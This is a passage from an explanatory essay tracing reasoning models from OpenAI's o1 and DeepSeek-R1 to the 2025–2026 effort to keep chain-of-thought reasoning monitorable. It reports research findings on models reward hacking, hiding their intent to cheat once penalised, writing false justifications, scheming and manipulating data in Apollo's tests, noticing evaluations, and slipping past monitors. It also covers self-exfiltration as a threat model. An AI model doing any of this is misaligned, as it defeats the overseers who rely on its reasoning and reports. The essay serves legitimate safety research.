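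The podcast is limited evidence, because its hosts were investors who asked about capability and products. Sutskever may also have thought of the two projects as connected, since he was jointly leading an alignment team during the months when Q\* produced its reported breakthrough. OpenAI's internal discussions from 2022 and 2023 would settle the matter, but they aren't public. Judging from what is public, safety arguments accompanied the investment but didn't drive it. The company had wanted better mathematical reasoning since at least 2021, and it committed further when the scores went up.

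### How much better o1 was

The September announcement contains scores for two versions of the model. OpenAI released the weaker one, o1-preview, and was still working on the version it called o1. These are the results with one attempt per question:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
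| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, Elo rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The 9.3% AIME score for GPT-4o comes from the announcement's appendix. The main text gives 12%. El-Kishky and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is much smaller than o1's gain over GPT-4o.

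On MATH, o1 did far better with a single solution than OpenAI's 2023 system did when its process reward model chose from 1,860 solutions. It also outscored experts with doctorates whom OpenAI hired to take GPQA Diamond, though El-Kishky and colleagues cautioned that this didn't make it more capable than a PhD in every respect. People who compared anonymous replies strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

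Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated what this improvement was worth almost a year after the launch. Its researchers looked at how benchmark scores had risen across OpenAI's earlier models as the company used more computing power for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. They fitted a curve *f* that turns an amount of computing power into a score. If GPT-4o used an amount *C* and o1 scored *s*, the gain is

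$$\frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C}$$

To match o1 on GPQA Diamond, an ordinary model would need about nine times the computing power used to train GPT-4o. Across other benchmarks and pairs of models, the gain was on the order of tenfold. OpenAI probably increased its training computation by less than 20% to achieve o1's gain.

The estimate is rough. For Anthropic's models, the plausible range ran from no gain to a hundredfold gain. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and it left out other improvements made over the same period. Part of the gain comes from longer thinking, which makes each use of the model more expensive. In Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, the training and the extra thinking contributed about equally. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, including one that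 tests creative writing and one in which the model guesses a photograph's location.

Even so, a method that improves results as much as several times the computing power would is extremely attractive to a company that spends heavily on computing. Once OpenAI had seen such results, it had enough commercial reason to continue whether or not anyone could read the chains of thought.

### Safety rules in the chain of thought

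At the launch, El-Kishky and colleagues claimed that chain of thought offered "significant advances for safety and alignment" because people could observe the model's thinking in a legible form, and because a model that reasoned about safety rules handled unfamiliar situations better.

The second reason refers to a technique that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. Developers had usually trained models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples of good and bad replies, from which the model had to infer the rule. With deliberative alignment, developers teach the model the text of the rules and how to reason about them. Suppose someone asks for instructions for breaking into a house and presents the request as a scene in a novel. The scene may not resemble anything that a model trained only on examples was taught to refuse. A model that reasons about the rule can write out that the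 person would end up with break-in instructions, and recognize that a burglar could use them too.

OpenAI reported these results:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to ordinary harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Safe replies to jailbreaks and difficult cases | 71.4% | 93.4% |
| Helpful replies to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 92.4% | 97.6% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's rules. The last row shows that o1-preview refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o. This matters because a model could get a perfect score on the first two rows by refusing everything.

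These are real improvements in the product's behavior, but the comparison doesn't show what caused them. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, and OpenAI didn't report scores for a version of o1-preview without the rules in its reasoning. The tests also measure whether a model resists users who want it to misbehave, not whether the model itself is planning something its developers wouldn't approve of, which was the danger that had interested Lanham.

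OpenAI gave legibility as a reason to monitor chains of thought, and it had already tried reading o1-preview's chains for signs of deception. In one flagged case, the model explained a word after noting in its chain of thought that the user seemed confused and might want the definition of a different word. In the system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, OpenAI wrote that it was excited about monitoring but warned that the chains might not be fully legible or faithful to the model's reasoning in the future, or even now. Its announcement of the model described the benefits with only a brief qualification, "assuming it is faithful and legible". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later presented tests of how well a monitor can use the chains.

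### Why users couldn't read it

Although OpenAI promoted legible reasoning, it didn't let users read o1's chain of thought. They saw a summary written by a model. The safety argument for this runs as follows:

1. A monitor can catch bad intentions only if the model writes them down.
2. If developers train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users, the model may learn to leave such things out.
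3. OpenAI therefore shouldn't train the chain in this way.
4. An untrained chain may contain things that the company doesn't want users to see, so it should stay hidden.

The second step is Lanham's 2022 warning. A company that shows the raw text to millions of customers will be under pressure to tidy it up, and hiding the text removes that pressure.

But El-Kishky and colleagues also listed user experience and "competitive advantage" among their reasons. A rival could train its own model on o1's chains if they were public. On the podcast, Brown compared hiding the chains to refusing to share a leading model's weights, and said he didn't think the decision had been contentious within OpenAI. One of the hosts praised the company for admitting the commercial motive.

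Willison, who builds software on language models, regarded the policy as a step backwards because he wanted to see how a model had handled his prompts. The policy also caused a problem for safety research, since OpenAI doubted that the chains were always faithful and outsiders couldn't check without the text. The argument above supports hiding the chains from the public, but not from independent researchers who have agreed not to publish them. Competitive advantage is a better explanation for hiding them so broadly.

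OpenAI's two safety claims are also in some tension. It said that it had integrated its policies into the chain of thought, and that it couldn't train "any policy compliance" onto the chain. Both could be true if OpenAI taught the model how to think about the rules but never penalised it for an unacceptable thought. OpenAI didn't explain this in the announcement, and a model that has learned what approved reasoning looks like may imitate it whether or not it was penalised for unacceptable thoughts.

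If a safety argument affected o1's development, it was most likely in OpenAI's decision not to train the chain of thought to be polite and compliant. That training would have been an obvious step for a company with a consumer product, and would have let OpenAI show the chain to users. OpenAI cited monitoring as a reason for not doing it. If OpenAI was sincere, the safety argument affected what o1's reasoning was like, but not whether or when o1 appeared. OpenAI's commercial reason for hiding the chain supported the same decision, so it is hard to tell how much the safety argument contributed.

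### The dispute among alignment researchers

In 2023, Paul Christiano argued that people can check more of a model's work when the model does it in text. Some alignment researchers welcomed o1 for this reason, but others thought the argument ignored how o1 had learned to reason.

Abram Demski, who had worked at MIRI, gave the best-known version of the objection in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024). He argued that o1 relied more heavily on reinforcement learning than earlier language models had. A system that learns by pursuing a reward will pursue whatever the reward measures, so developers have to specify what they want much more exactly. GPT-4 had learned mostly by imitating people and had picked up human concepts from them, so when asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, it doesn't suggest eliminating all the living things that could get it. Demski thought these borrowed concepts were good enough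 for a lot of useful work but might break down if developers optimised hard against them.

Demski also expected the chain of thought to become harder to interpret. When GPT-4 reasons step by step at a user's request, nobody has trained it to write text that has a special effect on itself. It reads its own steps much as it reads anyone else's, so any help they give probably comes from what they mean. OpenAI's training rewarded any text that led to better answers, which included odd phrases that happened to help the network as well as better reasoning. Over time, the model might develop a private language. Demski quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had joked that you can tell the reinforcement learning is working when models "cease to speak English in their chain of thought".

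OpenAI removed one pressure on the chain of thought by not training it for policy compliance, but the reward for right answers remained, so this objection still applies.

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that it depended on the alternative. He ranked four designs:

| Design | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A model with little reinforcement learning, inside a program that people wrote to organise its work | Best | Worst |
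| A model trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep them faithful | Second | Third |
| The same without those measures, so that the chain turns into a specialised jargon | Third | Second |
| A model that passes its thoughts along as internal numbers, without text | Worst | Best |

One measure he had in mind was to have a second model reword the chain as the first writes it, so that only the meaning gets through. Another was to have one model reason and a separate one write the reply, so that only the second is under pressure to sound agreeable.

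The two rankings are exact opposites, and Kokotajlo predicted that companies would "gleefully progress down this chain", explaining at each stage why things were still safe. He had no measurements to support either ranking, but his table shows why people who agreed about the risks could disagree about o1. Demski compared o1 with the first design, which was already in use, and saw a step backwards. People who expected companies to end up with the fourth design were relieved to see a powerful model that still wrote in English. Kokotajlo hoped that enough research on faithfulness could keep the industry at the second design for some time, possibly until AGI.

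Other readers doubted that o1 would drift so far from ordinary language. One said that backtracking seemed to depend on what the model had learned from human text, which would make English hard to abandon. This reader thought a model might invent a better language for mathematics, but that people could probably follow it because a program would have to check the proofs. Someone else replied that hardly anyone can understand Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, even though it is written in something like mathematical English.

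Demski didn't withdraw his view of o1, but he came to agree with the case for working on faithfulness. He called this work perhaps the most promising direction for safety research at the leading companies, given the incentives they faced.

According to *OpenAI o1*, a LessWrong post on the launch, METR (formerly ARC Evals) couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the models' abilities in the time it had access to them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o1-preview sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims and sometimes manipulated data to make a misaligned action look acceptable. Apollo had prompted it to misbehave, so the tests showed that the model could do these things, but not how inclined it was to do them. Demski wrote in the comments that it had been hard to say whether GPT-4 was honest or deceptive, but less so for o1, "since we can see it actively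 scheming to deceive". A reader asked whether being able to see the scheming wasn't a reason for optimism about reasoning models.

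## DeepSeek-R1, 2025

In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched o1 at mathematics, and published much of the method for building it. DeepSeek worked outside the Western alignment community. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his aims in two interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. By ChinaTalk's account, he valued innovation that didn't have to make money immediately, and he wanted to prove to other Chinese engineers that domestic teams could do "hardcore innovation". R1 is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether building a reasoning model required safety researchers.

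### Right answers in the right format

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the usual step of training on example solutions before reinforcement learning because it thought human solutions might hold the model back, since people often leave out the points where they checked their work or changed their minds.

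DeepSeek prompted R1-Zero to write its reasoning in a set format before the answer, and rewarded it only for a correct answer and the correct format. For math problems, a program compared the model's answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

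The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of *G* attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards. Attempt *i*, with reward *rᵢ*, gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes 16 attempts in the right format and 4 have the right answer. Each right attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely. If all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem.

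The January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. On MATH, accuracy improved most at the hardest level, from about 55% to 90%.

The chains of thought also grew longer, although DeepSeek hadn't rewarded length or supplied any long chains to copy. This was most likely because attempts with more checking were right more often and so earned more reward. The choice of algorithm may also have helped. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, and the older algorithm, PPO, adds up this penalty token by token, which can discourage long answers. DeepSeek used GRPO, which applies the penalty differently.

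DeepSeek measured the change by counting words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version Nature published in September 2025, reports in its supplement that these words became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the chains, found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders something.

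These counts show that the text changed, but not how much each "wait" contributed to the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Science News that it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read. It mixed languages in a single response and often didn't format its answers for users. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix this and to make the model useful for more than mathematics and code:

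1. It collected R1-Zero solutions with right answers and readable text. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more in the same way. DeepSeek then trained the base model on several thousand of these examples, which it called "cold start" data.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping the chain in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, leaving out chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on the whole set.
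4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

The finished model did about as well as o1 on most of the tests for which DeepSeek had scores for both. DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 in mainland China, so it used the scores OpenAI had published for its December 2024 version:

| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
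| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 74.6% | 90.2% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 759 | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, so R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. The later training stages helped more with programming. On the hardest problems in one coding test, R1-Zero scored 17% and R1 scored 34%.

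The rewriting also changed how the chains sound. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, while R1 tends to write "I". In the Nature version, DeepSeek attributes R1's vivid style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", so phrases such as "Hmm, okay, let me break this down" partly reflect editing rather than the model's natural way of thinking. DeepSeek also warns that the style could lead users to trust the model more than they should. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the researchers toned down their human-like descriptions of the model after reviewers' comments.

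In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It also scored the chain of thought for harmlessness, to find and reduce harmful content there. OpenAI said it had avoided doing this with o1 to keep the chain useful for monitoring. DeepSeek didn't test whether R1 learned to hide anything.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on process rewards

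DeepSeek also tried process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution. The researchers cite the DeepMind and OpenAI experiments and call the method reasonable, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists it among their unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

1. Outside well-structured problems, it is hard to say what counts as a single step.
2. It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Labels from other models may not be good enough, and people can't label steps on the scale required.
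3. A model in training learns to exploit a PRM's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the PRM takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek concluded that a process reward model (PRM) is good at ranking finished solutions or guiding a search, but that its benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computation. This is compatible with the earlier results, since OpenAI had used its PRM only to rank solutions and DeepMind had found no advantage in using one as a reward.

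DeepSeek published no scores from its experiments with process reward models (PRMs), and cautioned that its failure didn't prove the method couldn't work. It did publish an example of reward hacking with a different reward model, which scored helpfulness. As training continued, the helpfulness score of the model being trained rose while its performance on programming problems fell. Reward hacking is much harder when a program checks a numerical answer against the correct one.

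Besides process supervision, DeepSeek gave up on Monte Carlo tree search, a method behind the Go program AlphaGo, because a text can continue in far more ways than a game and it couldn't train a good enough model to guide the search. DeepSeek had no particular objection to ideas from safety research, but process supervision was the best candidate for a safety-motivated technique that reasoning models might have depended on. Whether or not OpenAI used it in o1, DeepSeek reached a similar level in mathematics without it.

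### The price of a single language

The extra reward in R1's second stage is the proportion of words in the chain that are in the target language. DeepSeek added it to the reward for accuracy:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain}}$$

This trades readability against accuracy. If a model answering in English switches to Chinese for 5% of its words, it loses 0.05 of reward. The switch increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points.

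DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the chains of thought in one language, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and programming scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the lower scores because people preferred the more readable text.

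Abram Demski had predicted that rewarding right answers would pull chains of thought away from ordinary language. Some drift did happen in the experiment, and stopping it took a deliberate reward, but the drift was fairly mild and showed no sign of a private code. DeepSeek suspects that R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, and a reader who knows both could presumably follow much of the result.

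Making the chains readable therefore sacrificed little performance, at least for one small model over about 5,000 training steps. A larger model that trained for longer might gain more from its own notation. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw chains might have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors". The reward also improved only one kind of legibility. A chain can be entirely in English and still leave out the real reason for the answer, and DeepSeek didn't measure faithfulness in this experiment.

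DeepSeek gave up some performance for readable reasoning, and it did so for product reasons. It describes the motive for the cold start data as "primarily product-driven", and says that mixed languages make a response harder to understand and users less satisfied. DeepSeek made this choice with no stated interest in monitoring, which suggests that safety researchers weren't needed to keep the text in a human language. But a company has little commercial reason to keep the reasoning readable if it hides the chain from users, as OpenAI did, or if the loss of performance becomes large.

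DeepSeek also applied its preference for readable reasoning to other developers' models. It used the 800,000 examples from the third stage, which it had filtered for readability, to train six smaller models from the open Qwen and Llama families. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Training small models to copy readable chains was therefore more effective than having them develop their own, and it took less compute.

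### How good a test it is

DeepSeek's early experiments, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, failed. But DeepSeek had a strong reason to keep going, because it knew that o1 worked and that OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* describes another Chinese model, Kimi k1.5, that learned to reason in a similar way at about the same time, and credits o1 with pioneering the approach. Both models appeared within months of o1. The idea may have been easy to discover, or both teams may have been following OpenAI.

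R1 is therefore good evidence that a laboratory could build a reasoning model without process supervision or a safety motive, but weak evidence about when someone would have done so if o1 hadn't existed. Safety researchers could still have hastened the arrival of reasoning models, but only by speeding up o1, and there is little public evidence that they did.

The training was also cheap once DeepSeek had a base model. DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That excludes earlier experiments and the roughly $6 million for the base model, but many companies could have afforded it.

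The second limitation is that R1-Zero didn't learn to reason from nothing. Its base model, V3-Base, had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked solutions. DeepSeek says this let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. DeepSeek also says that the base model's training data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base could have picked up habits from those answers that OpenAI had trained into its models, though not from o1, because the data ended in July 2024, before o1 was released.

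In the Nature version, DeepSeek added an experiment to address this. It trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, when o1's output was not yet available to train on. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 22.3% on the AIME, while the standard version of the same model scored 7.9%. This supports the claim that a model doesn't need examples from an earlier reasoning model, but the score is far below R1-Zero's, and a mathematics model will have been trained on many ordinary worked solutions. DeepSeek's wording doesn't make clear whether it also ran the experiment before o1 came out. If it did, it was using reinforcement learning to train reasoning before OpenAI showed that this worked.

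Within days of R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Fortune (2025) noted that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called the evidence "substantial" but gave no details. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure of this, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek's training method was good enough without such examples.

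The accusations continued in February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quoted a letter in which OpenAI told Congress that Chinese actors had "moved beyond chain-of-thought (CoT) extraction" to more elaborate methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek and two other companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Neither accusation establishes what went into R1. If DeepSeek did copy reasoning examples, the obvious place to use them would be R1's fine-tuning stages, so R1-Zero is the better test.

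DeepSeek did draw on alignment research, but on the work on human feedback rather than the case for legible reasoning. Paul Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human preferences in 2017, and it later became a standard way to train chatbots. DeepSeek designed GRPO as a simpler replacement for the algorithm developers commonly used for this training, and R1's last training stage uses reward models trained on ranked replies. R1-Zero, however, learned its long chains of thought without human ratings.

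## The campaign to keep reasoning monitorable, 2025–2026

By early 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek had released models that reasoned at length in text people could mostly read. Safety researchers no longer had to persuade anyone to build such models, but they worried that developers would make the text less useful for oversight, either by training models to write reasoning that looked acceptable or by letting them reason without writing it down.

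The campaign aimed to preserve monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness, because a chain can leave out most of the computation behind an answer and still reveal that the model plans to cheat.

### What the chains gave away

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described using one language model to read another's chain of thought. Reinforcement learning often gives a model ways to cheat. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests can write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. A reviewer who sees only the program may not be able to tell cheating from a clumsy attempt.

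The chain of thought often shows whether a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) collects phrases that models wrote in several studies, including "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". It also cites Baker's team's finding that monitors can catch more misbehaviour by reading chains of thought than by watching actions alone. The monitor could be a weaker model than the one it watched.

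Baker's team also tried penalising the model for expressing an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model stopped stating its intention but kept cheating. Tamera Lanham had warned of this in 2022, and the experiment gave developers a practical reason to avoid applying training pressure to the chain of thought.

A developer can cause a similar problem without penalising any thoughts. Suppose engineers read the chains of thought, fix any loopholes they find the model exploiting, and train again. They will miss the loopholes the model didn't write about, so after many rounds the remaining cheating will tend to leave no trace in the text. Korbak and colleagues, citing Baker's team, call this evolutionary pressure.

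### The position paper of July 2025

Tomek Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research. More than half of their paper's 41 authors worked at the three companies whose training methods it discusses: eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and five at Anthropic. Six worked at AISI, and the rest included people from Meta, Amazon and several non-profits. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, endorsed the paper, as did Samuel Bowman, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. All of them spoke for themselves, so the paper didn't commit any company.

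The core of the argument runs as follows:

1. A transformer has to write down intermediate results to get through a long enough chain of reasoning.
2. Models learn to write from human text. So far they use written results much as people do, which lets people follow them.
3. The worst things a model might do, such as secretly copying itself to outside computers, probably take long planning.
4. A monitor that reads the chain therefore has a good chance of seeing some of that planning.

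Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in monitoring. A model could come to give words private meanings, or write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They add that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which helps monitors today, but a future model could stop doing so.

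Advocates of monitoring trust a reasoning model's chain of thought more than the steps an older model writes when prompted. Developers train a model's ordinary output to look helpful and harmless, and steps written on request are part of that output. A reasoning model is usually rewarded for its final answer, so training doesn't directly reward making the steps look good. On this account, the training that made reasoning models powerful also made their chains of thought worth monitoring. Pachocki later wrote that progress on reasoning models had "enabled" chain-of-thought monitoring.

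The paper describes four threats to monitorability. Much more reinforcement learning could make the chain of thought drift away from ordinary English. Rewarding particular kinds of reasoning could teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader. Training final answers to please people could also affect the chain of thought, because the same network writes both. A new architecture could let a model reason at length without writing anything.

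Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a model became harder to monitor during training, for example, a company might return to an earlier version. It might also accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment. The requests would not oblige a company to stop training or releasing a model.

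The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took a similar position in an issue brief. It suggested that a developer might forgo a change that made a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought far less legible, much as DeepSeek had accepted slightly lower programming scores for readable text. It described its recommendations as considerations that others might outweigh.

The advice against rewarding the chain of thought rules out process supervision of it, which OpenAI argued in 2023 was the safer way to train. Two years later, safety researchers warned that rewarding the steps could make the chain unreliable as evidence of a model's reasoning. Schulman and Sutskever co-wrote the 2023 paper and endorsed the 2025 one, by Korbak and colleagues. That paper leaves room for both views, since rewarding good reasoning might improve safety more than the loss of monitorability reduces it.

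### Putting a number on monitorability

OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests in December 2025, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets the following April. Their score, g-mean², multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the proportion of cases with the behaviour in question that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the proportion of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case has a TPR of 100% but a TNR of 0%, so it scores 0.

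*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that is easier to run. A language model grades each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer).

Some researchers hoped to use such measurements in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), this would require developers to keep the chain of thought monitorable or train another model to translate it. They would also have to show that their model can't cause a catastrophe by reasoning internally. The researchers thought significant technical advances had to come first.

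### Who paid for the watching

The most visible public spending is on staff. AISI's Model Transparency and Situational Awareness teams wrote *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report on how oversight could deteriorate, and advertised for researchers and engineers when they announced it on LessWrong. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the teams interviewed 25 experts. By December 2026, AISI was calling monitorability a priority research area.

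Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute (the computing a model uses to produce text) that it monitors. The 20% doesn't apply to OpenAI's whole computing budget, much of which goes to training.

Philanthropic funding is harder to trace. Several of the position paper's authors worked at non-profits such as METR, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, but their affiliations don't show which grant, if any, paid for the work. Open Philanthropy's call for better tests of AI abilities had a much broader purpose than monitoring.

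OpenAI also recruited from the campaign. Korbak was working there by November 2025, when he gave the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), and he later helped write two of its studies of monitorability. Balesni joined too, as did Jasmine Wang, another author who had been at AISI. In October 2026, the Turkish technology site Webtekno reported in *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* that OpenAI had dismissed all three. According to the report, the company accused them of breaking its policies by sharing sensitive information with an outside AI safety organisation, and denied that the dismissals were connected to safety concerns they had raised. The three responded with a call to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI said it supported.

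This spending did not fund the first reasoning models, which already existed. AISI pays its staff to test models rather than build them. Inside a company, testing and building are harder to separate. If monitoring gives OpenAI the confidence to continue a training run, its spending on monitors also helps produce the next model.

### Hints that models don't mention

In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, would mention hints they had used. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the researchers added hints about the answers to the prompts containing the test questions. If a model chose B without the hint and C with it, the hint had evidently changed the answer, so a full account of the reasoning should mention it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average,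 and R1 in 39%.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

The test shows that models don't reliably volunteer information, and a monitor that depended on them admitting they had used a suggested answer would miss most cases. But a model can copy a suggested answer without long reasoning, so the test provides much less evidence about tasks that models can do only by writing out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues make this objection to existing faithfulness tests generally.

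Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava offered another reply in a July 2026 paper for ACL, a language technology conference. They showed that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

Reading more text doesn't always help a monitor. In a simulated security exercise, AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra check records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. According to Exame, OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. One possibility is that the chain contained a plausible excuse. AISI also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to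 process full chains only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective.

Other researchers have found problems in the chain of thought that were not visible from the actions alone. The chain can also show when a test is unrealistic. In November 2026, OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of Codex, its programming agent. Good behaviour on that test is therefore weak evidence that the models behave well in real use.

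### Whether the text is thinking at all

Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, has a more basic objection. In 2026 his group presented a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning titled "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!" Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* summarises the evidence on his side:

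- His laboratory replaced correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.
- A model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still got the right answer.
- Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions.

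Kambhampati hypothesizes that the extra text makes the right answer more likely without describing how the model finds it. He compares it to mumbling to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

This evidence weakens the case for some uses of a chain more than others. A monitor can use the text to detect cheating if the text predicts it, even when some steps don't contribute to the answer, and Baker's team found that the text did help. But if models can reach right answers through irrelevant or invalid steps, a chain that shows no sign of cheating doesn't prove that the model isn't cheating. Korbak and colleagues similarly warn against a false sense of safety.

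Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He dismissed Apple researchers' earlier criticism of AI reasoning, attributing their results to a quirk in now-obsolete models. His reply better supports the claim that models can solve hard problems than the claim that their text explains how they do so. As evidence for his view, he cited the chain of thought that OpenAI had released for a new mathematical proof, but Quanta noted that OpenAI had released a rewritten summary instead. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' raw chains private, so outsiders can seldom check such claims.

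### A reassurance that lasted six months

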